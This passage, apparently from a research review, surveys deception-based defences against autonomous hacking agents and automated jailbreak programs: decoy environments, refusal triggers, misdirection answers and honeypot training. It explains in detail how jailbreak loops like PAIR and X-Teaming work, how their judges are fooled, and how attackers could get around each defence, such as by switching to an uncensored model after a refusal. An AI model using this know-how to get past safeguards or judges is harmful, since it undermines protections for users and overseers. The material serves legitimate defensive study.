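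A stricter test would have compared the context bomb with a fake secret that had harmless contents. Still, a decoy alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a later study with a different set of models, agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs even though the account contained ordinary canaries.

Which topics worked depended on who had built and hosted the model. Passages on sensitive biological topics stopped the two Western models, while passages in Chinese on politically sensitive subjects stopped Chinese models that Tracebit used through Chinese providers. Adding prompt-injection wording made the passages more effective in many cases. A defender can choose a topic that affects other companies' models but not the ones it uses.

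Tracebit points out that the two strongest attackers, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also the two that context bombs stopped completely. A likely reason is that their developers gave them strict biology safeguards, which have little to do with hacking skill. Tracebit could not test Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked the attacks themselves, which left nothing for a context bomb to stop.

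A model without safeguards can read the passage and carry on, and Tracebit has not tested any such models. Its results for Chinese models may also depend on the providers' filters, which a privately run copy would lack. In Tracebit's illustrated example, the run ends with an error message from DeepSeek's service.

If a hosted model refuses, the attacker's harness could switch automatically to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's staff did by hand. It could also delete the last thing the agent read and try again.

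If the refusal fails, the defender still has the canary. In Tracebit's test, no agent completed an attack route without setting off an alarm.

### False environments that grow as the agent explores

An agent can check a single planted file and find nothing behind it. AgentSnare, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues built after the older traps failed, creates more of the false environment whenever the agent looks further. A small program in front of the real application advertises a maintenance login in places attackers routinely inspect, such as page comments and the headers sent with a page. The login leads to what looks like an ordinary server.

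If the agent opens a file that does not exist yet, a language model writes it. A configuration file, for example, might contain the address of an internal database and an account for it. Before the agent sees the file, ordinary software checks that it suits the command, agrees with everything the agent has already seen and contains no real secrets. The software then records the new details in a ledger. Answers to later commands about the same file or account come from the ledger, so they stay consistent and don't require the language model again.

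Using a large model for this would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a small one on simulated attacks. At each step, one model wrote several possible decoys, and another model, playing the attacker, chose its next action after seeing each. The researchers kept the decoy that most often led the simulated attacker to continue exploring, then repeated the process from there. This produced 24,807 training examples.

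Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared AgentSnare with Cowrie, a honeypot with scripted replies, and HoneyLLMd, whose replies come from a language model. They counted how many of an agent's tool calls went to the decoy, both overall and after the agent first entered it. They also measured how often the proof of success that agents tried to submit came from the decoy.

| Defence | Share of all calls that went to the decoy | Share after first entry | Submissions based on decoy evidence | Pairings in which an attack succeeded |
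|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| The 13 older traps | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

The agents failed even though only half of their calls went to the decoy. The decoy may therefore work less by wasting an agent's time than by convincing it that it has already succeeded, which gives it less reason to keep attacking the real application. The ledger also seems to help. In a separate test with a weaker attacker and decoys written by GPT-6 Luna, attacks succeeded on four of 15 applications without the ledger and on one with it, though these numbers are small.

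The real application remained vulnerable throughout, so AgentSnare works only while the agent keeps pursuing the decoy. Each agent was limited to 200 tool calls, and one with a larger budget might return to the real flaw. The 29 pairings that attackers could win without a defence are more informative than the other 31, which would probably have stayed safe anyway.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) found a much smaller effect with a related design. AgentTrap gives a web application fake addresses that ordinary visitors have no reason to request. A language model answers any agent that tries them, and gives stronger hints of a weakness as the agent becomes more persistent. The model eventually tries to obtain a credential from the attacker's own machine.

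The researchers tested eight agents, each with two models and three runs per model. The agents broke into the real application in 46 of 48 runs (95.8 percent) without a defence and in 38 of 48 (79.2 percent) with AgentTrap. Five of the eight prevented attacks were by two agents, both running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model. AgentTrap prevented no attacks by Claude Code with either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5.

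The difference between the two systems may come partly from the target. AgentTrap was tested on one application with a flaw that nearly every agent found, so a decoy had little chance of diverting them. AgentTrap was also not designed to keep agents busy for as long as possible. A fixed false reply was effective at making agents spend more time and tokens, but they still broke in on 44 of 48 runs.

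### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tried to cut attackers off from the real application without their noticing. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to target. Another model call plans decoy pages and fake credentials. During an attack, a router monitors each client. If a client uses a decoy or sends an attack pattern to one of the listed places, the router treats it as a confirmed attacker and sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

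Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in 5 of 40 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had adopted within weeks of its release in July 2026, succeeded in 20 of the same 40 tasks without the defence and in none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks not used in the design, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to zero.

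In 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, ARTEX's attack still worked, but on the copy. Across all its runs against this defence and an extended version of it, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, which would have given its operator false information. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against the same two defences.

The defense is weakest before the router confirms the attacker, when requests still reach the real application. On the original tasks, the router typically confirmed ARTEX after six requests and 27 seconds. The list of likely targets included the vulnerable code in only 22 of 39 plans, but ARTEX tried many other things and soon touched a decoy or another listed place, which exposed it. A more careful attacker might go straight to the flaw, and one that changed its network address would start again as an unknown client.

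In 28 of the 51 valid runs against ARTEX, the router confirmed the attacker from an attack pattern rather than a decoy. Blocking the client at that point might have protected the application just as well, but Roh and colleagues did not test this. The copy could still have an advantage, because an attacker whose attack appears to work isn't warned to change address and try again, as a blocked attacker would be.

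Planning the defence cost about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application, and the defence needed no language model during the attack. In the extended version, a model added new decoys during the attack. This cost nearly $2 more per attack and brought no statistically significant improvement.

### Nine traps in one cloud account

Tracebit's October 2026 study uses the term "context bomb" for a wider range of traps. Some lead the agent into cracking encrypted files one after another, waiting for a slow password-recovery service, or reading an endless series of pages. Another is meant to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions. Tracebit tested nine techniques, separately and together, on seven models in 773 runs. Each agent had two hours and a low-level login to a test account that contained ordinary canaries. Tracebit left out runs that ended in a refusal or a block by the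 provider, so these results do not depend on the models' safeguards.

| Measure | Canaries only | Canaries and all nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that did so within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Objectives reached per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra's average running time | 9 minutes | 81 minutes |
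| GPT-6 Astra's average cost per run | $5.55 | $21.77 |

The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached no objectives in 40 runs against the combined traps. GLM 5.3 reached one in 2 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 of 10 and GPT-6 Astra in 8 of 10. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. In its July test, the most capable models had been the easiest to stop because those traps relied on safeguards rather than mistakes.

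Some of the traps delayed agents without stopping them. Encrypted files increased GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but it still reached an objective in all ten runs. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to shut the agent out. Average times can understate a trap's effect because they leave out runs that never reached an objective. When GPT-5.6 Cyber faced a trap that kept it working on a web server's replies, it reached an objective in only four of ten runs, so its average time covers only those four.

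Of the traps Tracebit highlights, the most effective on its own was a fake security report that labelled the account's real targets as canaries. With this report alone, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched.

In Tracebit's earlier tests, agents were less successful when warned about decoys, but as Cox pointed out in July, defenders do not write the attacker's instructions. The fake report puts the warning in the agent's environment instead. Because this exploits the agent's caution, an agent that is better at avoiding decoys could be easier to steer away from real assets.

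However, Tracebit acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it, but does not explain why. One possibility is that the report lists the real targets, although it calls them canaries, which helps any agent that doubts or tests the labels. Planting such a report could therefore speed up the most capable attackers.

The consulting firm Booz Allen claims a similar overall reduction. In *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*, Sant-Miller reports that the firm's strongest combination of traps cut attackers' success by more than 95 percent in two-hour tests. Booz Allen does not give the number of runs or name the models. The combination also triggered existing security controls, which can isolate a machine or block a connection, so deception may account for only part of the reduction.

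Tracebit and Booz Allen both sell deception products. The other results come from academic researchers, who also tested systems they designed but generally published more detail about individual tests.

### Assumptions and costs

Planted instructions work only if the attacker's model obeys text it finds in its surroundings. Developers have a strong reason to remove this weakness, because criminals use it against ordinary customers. Refusal triggers work only if there is a safeguard somewhere between the agent and its next command, and an attacker can avoid it by switching to a different model or provider.

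False environments assume less about the attacking agent. Whether or not its model has safeguards, an agent has to act on what it finds because it has no other way to learn about an unfamiliar target. But a capable agent can check what it finds against other evidence, so the environment has to stay convincing for longer. Moving the attacker to a copy of the target depends even less on deceiving the model, but the defender has to recognise the attacker in time.

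| Trap | What it assumes about the attacker's model | Cost to the defender | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions (Mantis, CHeaT) | It follows or believes text found on the target | Small: fixed text or simple fake services | Stops the agent or keeps it in a loop, but the older traps failed against newer models |
| Refusal trigger (Tracebit, July) | The model or its provider has safeguards that the text can set off | Small, though the text needs testing against each model | Ends the run early and costs the attacker little |
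| Growing environment (AgentSnare) | It finds the decoy more promising than the real target | A small model on one graphics card | Uses up about half of the agent's calls and produces false reports of success |
| Isolated copy (Roh and colleagues) | It attacks openly enough for the router to recognise it | About $2 per application for planning, plus running the copy | The attack may succeed, but on the wrong system |
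| Fixed time-wasting traps (Tracebit, October) | It pursues false leads or believes false warnings | Small: no model needed during the attack | Runs last 2.8 to 8.9 times as long and cost 1.6 to 3.9 times as much |

A trap that uses a language model can cost the defender more than the attacker. Wang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that if AgentSnare used a leading commercial model, each trapped agent would cost the defender between $0.72 and $3.61. Trapping 32 agents at once could cost up to $485 an hour, and an attacker could run up that bill deliberately. Their small model avoids these fees and answers most commands in about 0.16 seconds, but the defender still has to provide the hardware.

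The attacker's cost is an even less certain measure of success. In Tracebit's October test, cost per objective rose 23-fold, mostly because agents reached fewer objectives and partly because they spent more. Higher spending may not deter someone who uses stolen access or runs an open model on machines they already have. Tracebit considers keeping agents from their objectives more valuable than wasting attackers' time or money, because some attackers have plenty of both and can run many attempts in parallel.

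## Misleading answers in place of refusals

Some attackers use prompts called jailbreaks to get past a model's safeguards and obtain forbidden content, such as instructions for making a weapon. In misdirection, the model's owner answers a detected attempt with harmless text that looks like successful compliance, rather than with a refusal.

### The automated jailbreak loop

Attackers can use programs to search for jailbreaks. A typical program repeats four steps:

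1. A language model proposes a prompt.
2. The program sends the prompt to the target.
3. The attacker's judge, often another language model, scores the answer.
4. The first model uses the score to write a better prompt.

PAIR refines prompts for one forbidden request until an automated judge reports success. GPTFuzz produces variations on templates, and AutoDAN-Turbo records successful strategies for reuse. X-Teaming plans conversations that begin harmlessly and move gradually towards the forbidden request. All four depend on a judge because reading thousands of answers by hand would take too long.

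*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* tracked 100 PAIR attacks on a filter that screened incoming prompts, to show how attack programs learn from easily recognised refusals. The filter stopped 88 percent of the attacks at the first attempt, but 80 percent had got through by the fourth and all of them by the fifth. The sample contained only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the final figure was bound to be 100 percent. The researchers also did not test the same program without feedback, which would have shown how much the refusals helped.

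### Judges that accept empty answers

Judges are much less reliable when an answer is harmless but doesn't refuse. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack that translated forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic. The attack had reportedly succeeded 43 percent of the time against GPT-4. One published excerpt seemed to show the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full answers contained nothing anyone could use.

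To measure the problem, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to forbidden requests and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1. They compared automated judges with these human ratings. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average, and PAIR's judge scored them 0.15 too high. The researchers' own judge, StrongREJECT, scored them only 0.01 too high. It gives refusals a zero and scores any other answer by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing it is.

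The study also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so an attacker can receive empty answers even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Defenders who use misdirection produce such answers deliberately. *Snare* (2026) tested a defence against AutoDAN, an attack program that counts any answer without a refusal as a success. Every answer that AutoDAN counted as a success was harmless on two of the three models tested, and 96 percent were harmless on the third.

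### A model of blocking and misdirection

Soosahabi and Namsani analyse one round of an automated attack. A defence inspects the target model's answer before the attacker sees it. If the answer is flagged as harmful, the defence replaces it with a refusal or a misdirection. The attacker's judge then accepts or rejects what it receives. Accepted answers become candidates, and the attacker has time to check K of them by hand. The round succeeds if at least one of those K is really harmful.

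The outcome depends on six probabilities, given here with simpler letters than in the paper and with values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Probability that… | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | the target's original answer is harmful | 0.10 |
| m | the defence misses a harmful answer | 0.05 |
| f | the defence flags a harmless answer | 0.01 |
| j | the judge rejects a harmful answer that got through | 0.10 |
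| e | the judge accepts an ordinary harmless answer | 0 |
| d | the judge accepts a misdirection | 0.80 |

The judge's positive predictive value, v, is the proportion of its candidates that are really harmful. If the defence blocks, and the judge recognises every refusal, then

v = qm(1 − j) ÷ [qm(1 − j) + (1 − q)(1 − f)e]

The numerator is the probability that an answer is harmful, gets past the defence and is accepted by the judge. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the judge accepts a harmless answer by mistake.

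Misdirection gives the judge another way to be wrong. The defence flags an answer with probability q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f, and the judge accepts the replacement with probability d. The denominator therefore grows, while the numerator stays the same:

v = qm(1 − j) ÷ [qm(1 − j) + (1 − q)(1 − f)e + d(q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f)]

Each check finds a harmful answer with probability v, so all K checks fail with probability (1 − v)ᴷ. The attacker's chance of success therefore cannot exceed

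1 − (1 − v)ᴷ

Blocking sets no limit on the attacker's chance of success in the worst case, where the attacker's prompts are so good that the target would always give a harmful answer (q = 1). The judge then never sees an ordinary harmless answer, so every candidate is real (v = 1) and the attacker needs only one. If each attempt has at least a fixed chance ε > 0 of producing a candidate, the chance of having none after N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. This approaches 0 as N grows, so the chance of success approaches 1. With misdirection, v stays below 1 however long the attack runs, so the chance of success also stays below 1 for any fixed number of checks.

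### A worked example

With the example values, 10,000 attempts would produce 1,000 harmful answers. The defence misses 50 of these, and the judge accepts 45 of the 50. The defence flags the other 950 harmful answers, along with 90 harmless ones. If it replaces these 1,040 answers with misdirections, the judge accepts 832 of them.

| | Blocking | Misdirection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidates | 45 | 45 |
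| False candidates | 0 | 832 |
| Predictive value | 1 | 0.051 |
| Maximum chance of success with 1 check | 1 | 0.05 |
| Maximum chance of success with 10 checks | 1 | 0.41 |
| Maximum chance of success with 100 checks | 1 | 0.995 |

The attacker receives the same 45 harmful answers whether the defense uses refusals or misdirection. Misdirection hides them among false answers, so finding the first harmful one takes about 20 checks on average instead of one. Fourteen checks give a better than even chance of finding one. Better prompts would make little difference, because even at q = 1 the limit on that chance for ten checks rises only to 0.44.

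Misdirection therefore protects most when answers are hard to check. Someone who asks for a chemical procedure may need a laboratory and an expert to find out whether it works, while someone who asks for code to exploit a flaw can run it on a test machine. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where a program can easily check every result, such as an attempt to obtain a secret key.

The example overstates the benefit of misdirection because it assumes that the judge never accepts an ordinary harmless answer. If the judge accepts one in ten of them, blocking gives a predictive value of only 0.048, and ten checks succeed at most 39 percent of the time. Misdirection lowers that limit to 23 percent, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 100 to 41 percent when the judge makes no such errors. Real judges do make them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that when an attack tries many variations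 and stops at the first one its judge accepts, that acceptance is weak evidence of a real jailbreak.

A stricter judge also weakens misdirection. Soosahabi and Namsani combined six judges. When three had to give a score above 0.7 out of 1, the group accepted 71 percent of misdirections and missed 3 percent of harmful answers. When four had to give a score above 0.9, it accepted only 8 percent of misdirections but missed 18 percent of harmful answers. This trade-off, which the researchers emphasise, favours the attacker. If the defence misses 5 percent of harmful answers, the stricter rule raises the limit on the attacker's success with five checks from 29 to 88 percent in the worst case.

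The analysis covers only one round, so it may understate the benefit of misdirection. In a longer attack, a program that treats a misleading answer as progress may base its next prompts on it and move further from its goal.

### Testing CMPE

To test the idea, Soosahabi and Namsani built a method called Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement (CMPE). Each answer has three parts. First, a small language model writes a sentence or two agreeing to help. Software then shuffles the words of the attacker's request and adds some connecting words, and the model expands the result into a passage of about 200 words. The passage stays close to the topic, but the shuffling has destroyed the original request. The answer ends with a detailed follow-up question, as if the model were ready to continue.

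The shuffling matters for safety because the small model has had its refusals removed. When the researchers simply asked it for a persuasive but harmless answer, it sometimes gave a harmful one, and its harmless answers often failed to fool the judge.

The researchers tested six judges on answers to 500 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each request, every judge scored one harmful answer and one CMPE misdirection ten times each. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and treated the average as the probability of acceptance. By this measure, each judge accepted between 43 and 98 percent of the misdirections. Two judges used StrongREJECT's scoring rules, which are meant to catch empty answers, and still accepted 63 and 74 percent. Those rules reward answers that seem specific and convincing, and a misdirection can seem both without being useful.

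The researchers then ran three complete attack programs on 50 AdvBench requests each. The targets were Vicuna (an older open model) and a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed. A separate model, Llama Guard, inspected the answers and either blocked the harmful ones or replaced them using CMPE.

| Attack program | Target | Blocking: claimed successes | Blocking: real successes | CMPE: claimed successes | CMPE: real successes |
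|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR | Altered Llama 3 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | Altered Llama 3 | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Altered Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

Of the 217 successes reported under CMPE, 1 was real, compared with 41 of 84 under blocking. CMPE also ended many attacks early. GPTFuzz stopped after about 7 attempts on average, compared with 34 to 38 under blocking, because it had classified an attempt as successful. On Vicuna, however, AutoDAN-Turbo usually ran to its limit without reporting a success, possibly because misleading scores left it with no good strategy to build on.

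Each run ended when the judge first marked an answer as a success, so the results describe an attacker who accepts that answer. The theory predicts the greatest benefit in this case. The results don't show how often the programs would have succeeded if someone had read the false answers, discarded them and restarted the search.

### Scoring a defence that fools the scorer

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) notes that almost every jailbreak paper uses an automated judge to decide which attacks succeeded. This is a particular problem when testing misdirection, because the defence is designed to make judges count failed attacks as successes. If the same judge guides the attack and scores the experiment, a defence that works perfectly will appear to fail every time. An independent judge may be fooled in the same way.

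Soosahabi and Namsani recorded which answers came from CMPE, confirmed that they were harmless and counted them as false successes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 independently classified the other claimed successes, and the researchers settled disagreements by reading the answers. This makes the count of real successes fairly trustworthy, although it covers only 50 requests per test.

### ProAct

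*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* presents ProAct, which acts when the target model refuses a request. A second model receives a short summary of the topic and writes a harmless answer that is meant to look harmful. It is not given the original request, which reduces the risk that it will comply. A third model judges whether the answer looks like a real jailbreak. If it doesn't, the second model tries again using the third model's criticism.

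Many of the resulting answers are meaningless strings. For example, an answer may present a series of emoji, hexadecimal digits or Morse code as an encoding of the full instructions. Judges often score the answer as if the string did contain the instructions, without decoding it. A judge running on GPT-5 gave 100 of ProAct's answers an average score of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance.

The researchers tested ProAct with four attack programs, six target models and four sets of harmful requests, for a total of 96 combinations. The success rates below are their results averaged across models and request sets.

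| Attack program | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

ProAct left the attack success rate below 5 percent in 48 of the 96 combinations, but 18 of those were already below 5 percent without it. X-Teaming still succeeded 52–78 percent of the time against the smaller Qwen model and 53–80 percent of the time against the larger one. On one set of requests to Llama 3, ProAct reduced X-Teaming's success rate only from 79 to 69 percent. ProAct worked much better on GPT-OSS, where it reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 76–100 percent to 3–16 percent.

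Some of these figures may depend on the sample. In the main test, which used 100 requests from the AIR-Bench benchmark, ProAct reduced X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-OSS from 89 to 11 percent. On the full set of 3,817 requests, the rate fell only to 30 percent.

X-Teaming probably does well because ProAct acts only after the target refuses. A conversation that starts harmlessly may never provoke a refusal, especially from a model that rarely refuses. Tests on GPT-4.1-mini support this. When the researchers added a filter that inspected outgoing answers and could trigger ProAct, X-Teaming succeeded at most 2 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 26 percent when the filter only blocked answers. The combination did little against DAGR, which still succeeded 30 to 41 percent of the time.

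The ProAct results also have a scoring problem. The researchers took the success rates from the attack programs' reports, but ProAct works by making those programs report false successes. The researchers count these false successes as successful defences, so they must have separated them from the real ones, though they don't explain how.

In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ProAct separately on GPT-4o, using five conversational attacks. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o's original answer at the end was harmful, before any defence had altered it, so misleading answers could not distort the measure. ProAct, which misdirects the attacker when the model refuses, reduced average success from 58 to 42 percent. The best ordinary filter in the comparison, which only blocked, reduced it to 40 percent.

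### Misdirection without detection

Gong and colleagues also built a defence that doesn't have to identify attacks. Their system, D-Judge, rewrites every answer so that it looks more harmful to a judge but keeps its meaning. A separate program rejects any version whose meaning differs from the original's. An attack program may then treat a harmless answer as progress and build on it, or stop as if the attack had succeeded.

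D-Judge reduced the average success rate of the same five attacks to 9 percent, compared with 42 percent for ProAct. Part of this reduction came from attacks stopping too early. When X-Teaming continued after receiving the highest possible score, its success rate against D-Judge rose from 17 to 31 percent, still below the 73 percent it achieved without a defence.

Because D-Judge preserves meaning, it passes on any harmful answer the target gives, and it protects only by making the attack less likely to reach such an answer. It also rewrites the text that every user receives, which lowered the model's average score on a test of ordinary conversation from 9.0 to 8.3 out of 10. That test also uses an automated judge, so D-Judge may have distorted this score too.

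D-Judge is also unlikely to stop an attacker who perfects a prompt on another model and then uses it once, and CMPE has a similar limit. If a prompt would make the unprotected model give a harmful answer and the detector misses it, a single use succeeds, whether the defence blocks the prompts it detects or answers them misleadingly.

### HoneyTrap

CMPE and ProAct usually make an attack program stop sooner. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep the attacker talking. It has four roles, each played by a language model. One delays and gives vague answers, and another writes detailed, technical-sounding answers that don't help the attacker. A third records the attacker's tactics, and the fourth coordinates the others. The answers become more deceptive as the conversation becomes more suspicious.

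The researchers wrote 100 attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns and tested HoneyTrap on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all now old. A GPT-4 judge scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and an attack counted as successful if any answer scored at least 4. Average attack success rates were between 6 and 14 percent against HoneyTrap, compared with 11 to 26 percent against the best of four simpler defences on each model. The simpler defences all add safety instructions or similar text to the prompt.

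A smaller check with other judges was less favourable to HoneyTrap. Human raters found that attacks succeeded 6 percent of the time against HoneyTrap, 6 percent against one simpler defence and 5 percent against another, Self-Reminder, which instructs the model to behave responsibly. According to a judge from DeepSeek, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against Self-Reminder and 7 percent against HoneyTrap. Li and colleagues nevertheless state that HoneyTrap had the lowest attack success rate with every judge.

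On the main test, HoneyTrap "misled" the attacker in 53 to 67 percent of conversations, roughly twice as often as the best alternative. A conversation counted if at least one answer scored exactly 2, which the researchers interpret as misleading. Nobody measured whether an attacker believed the answers, so the figure doesn't show how often HoneyTrap deceived one.

The researchers also found that attackers used more tokens in conversations with HoneyTrap, and that the difference grew with the number of turns. However, an attacker who notices that the answers are empty can limit this extra use by leaving.

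### Missed attacks and human readers

CMPE and ProAct can replace only answers already identified as harmful or refused, so their protection depends heavily on detection. If the defence in the worked example missed 20 percent of harmful answers instead of 5, the limit on success with ten checks would rise from 41 to about 90 percent. Improving the detector may therefore help more than improving the misleading answers. It would also mean that fewer innocent users receive them.

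The theory also assumes that the detector and the attacker's judge make unrelated mistakes. But if an answer is disguised well enough to pass the detector, the judge may also misclassify it. That would help the defender, because the attacker would discard more real successes. An attacker whose judge differs greatly from the detector would discard fewer.

A person who reads the answers is harder to fool. Soosahabi and Namsani designed CMPE to mislead judges and did not test it on human attackers. A 200-word passage of shuffled words probably wouldn't fool a careful reader. ProAct's coded strings would take a little longer to expose, since the reader would have to try decoding them. If each check took five minutes, the fourteen checks that give an even chance in the worked example would take 70 minutes.

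A misleading answer would be hard to check only if it resembled real instructions so closely that exposing the error took an expert or an experiment. Neither CMPE nor ProAct is designed to produce such answers. They would also be more dangerous to an innocent person who followed them, and they would make it harder to justify having an assistant lie. Soosahabi and Namsani accept that chatbots may still need to refuse clearly to warn or inform ordinary users. They consider misdirection better suited to exchanges between AI agents, where no person would read the false answer.

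All these defences also require the owner to control which outputs reach the user. With open weights the owner loses that control, so the model itself would have to be trained to give any false answers.

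## Training models to fail with useless or false answers

Some researchers have tried to change the model itself so that an attacker who gets past its refusals and any filters receives a useless or false answer.

### Useless answers as training data

Ordinary safety training treats all harmful answers alike, whether they contain working instructions or nonsense. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *Training with Honeypots* that models tend to assign higher probabilities to answers scored as more harmful. A model whose safeguards fail is therefore likely to give a useful answer.

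To change this, they made a dataset of "honeypots", by which they mean useless answers rather than fake systems. A version of Qwen-3 8B that does not refuse requests wrote answers that would look harmful to an automated judge. It also had to explain why nobody could follow them. Slides by Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the dataset's size as 5,000 and show one answer about writing hate mail, which begins by telling the reader to find invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four judges rated this answer harmful.

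In a sample of 1,000, standard judges flagged 84 to 95 percent of the honeypots, compared with 92 to 96 percent of genuinely harmful answers. A stricter judge, told to look for usable guidance and reject honeypots, flagged 36 percent of the honeypots and 78 percent of the harmful answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, people rated the honeypots 1.5 for usefulness and the harmful answers 3.4. The honeypots are much less useful, but some are still harmful.

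### The preference loss

Training first makes both kinds of answer unlikely. A model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. Let s(x, y) be the average logarithm of these probabilities for answer y to request x. The more probable the answer, the closer s is to zero. For both honeypots and harmful answers, the model incurs a penalty of

[max(0, τ + s(x, y))]²

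where τ is a threshold, normally 5. The penalty disappears once the answer is improbable enough.

A preference loss then compares a honeypot u with a working answer w to the same request:

L = −log σ(β[s(x, u) − s(x, w) − m])

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), m is the margin by which the honeypot should be more probable, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Without the preference loss, s was 3.53 lower for honeypots on average, so their tokens were about 34 times less probable. With β = 2 and m = 0.5, that gap gives a loss of about 8.1. After training with these values, s was 0.66 higher for honeypots, so their tokens were about twice as probable and the loss was about 0.5.

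The formula adapts direct preference optimisation, a common method for training a model to favour one answer over another. The usual version measures improvement relative to the original model. Because the original model assigns honeypots a very low probability, training could succeed by that measure without ever making them more probable than working answers. Simko and colleagues therefore removed the comparison with the original model.

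A strong preference can reduce usable answers less than a weak one. In one test, the strongest setting raised the share of attacks that the HarmBench judge rated successful from 58 to 66 percent, but lowered the share of those successes with usable guidance from 58 to 43 percent. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimated fall in usable answers from about 34 to 29 percent of all attacks. By the same estimate, the weakest setting reduced them to about 25 percent.

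### Judged and operational success

Simko and colleagues added honeypots to two defences. One uses only the thresholds described above. The other, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal activity while processing a harmful answer no longer resembles the original. With circuit breaking, they disrupted the activity for honeypots too and added the preference loss. They kept a probability threshold because training might otherwise change the internal activity without making the harmful text less likely.

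In the main test, an attacking model learned by trial and error to write jailbreaks for a particular target. Below, "judged success" is the average success rate across four judges, including the strict one, and "operational success" is the strict judge's rate alone.

| Model and defence | Judged success without honeypots | Judged success with honeypots | Operational success without honeypots | Operational success with honeypots |
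|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, thresholds | 79% | 60% | 58% | 32% |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breaking | 47% | 55% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen-3 8B, thresholds | 74% | 53% | 60% | 39% |
| Qwen-3 8B, circuit breaking | 73% | 55% | 44% | 8% |

The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the judge. For Qwen-3 8B with circuit breaking and honeypots, a judge called WildGuard counted 94 percent of attacks as successful, while the strict judge counted 8 percent.

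Honeypots made circuit breaking worse on Llama-3 8B. The researchers had chosen the training settings using another kind of attack, which adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. The strong preference that worked best against that attack did badly in this test. They tested a third model, Qwen-3 14B, only against that other attack. Honeypots reduced the attack's operational success rate to zero, from 7 percent with thresholds and from 12 percent with circuit breaking.

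Six AI safety researchers from outside the project also rated answers from Qwen-3 8B. With circuit breaking, honeypots lowered the average usefulness from 1.95 to 0.84 out of 4, but the share of refusals rose from 25 to 57 percent. Assuming refusals scored zero, the average usefulness of the other answers fell only from about 2.6 to 2.0, so much of the improvement came from extra refusals rather than worse instructions.

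Attackers can also get around nonsense answers easily. When Simko and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with thresholds and the most absurd honeypots, every answer that HarmBench judged harmful was also usable. With the most realistic honeypots, 47 percent were usable. But the strict judge considered 76 percent of those realistic honeypots usable, almost the same share as for genuinely harmful answers, so a developer that used them would be training its model on material close to what it wants to suppress. Qwen-3 8B showed no clear pattern.

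Adding honeypots lowered scores on four tests of general ability by at most about 1.5 points, but did not reliably protect against an attacker who can train on real harmful answers. In one test, the attacker used such answers to optimise a short prefix to the prompt. Honeypots made Llama-3 8B less resistant to this attack and Qwen-3 8B with circuit breaking more resistant. The prefix does not change the weights, so whatever it recovers was still in the model.

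### False facts about dangerous subjects

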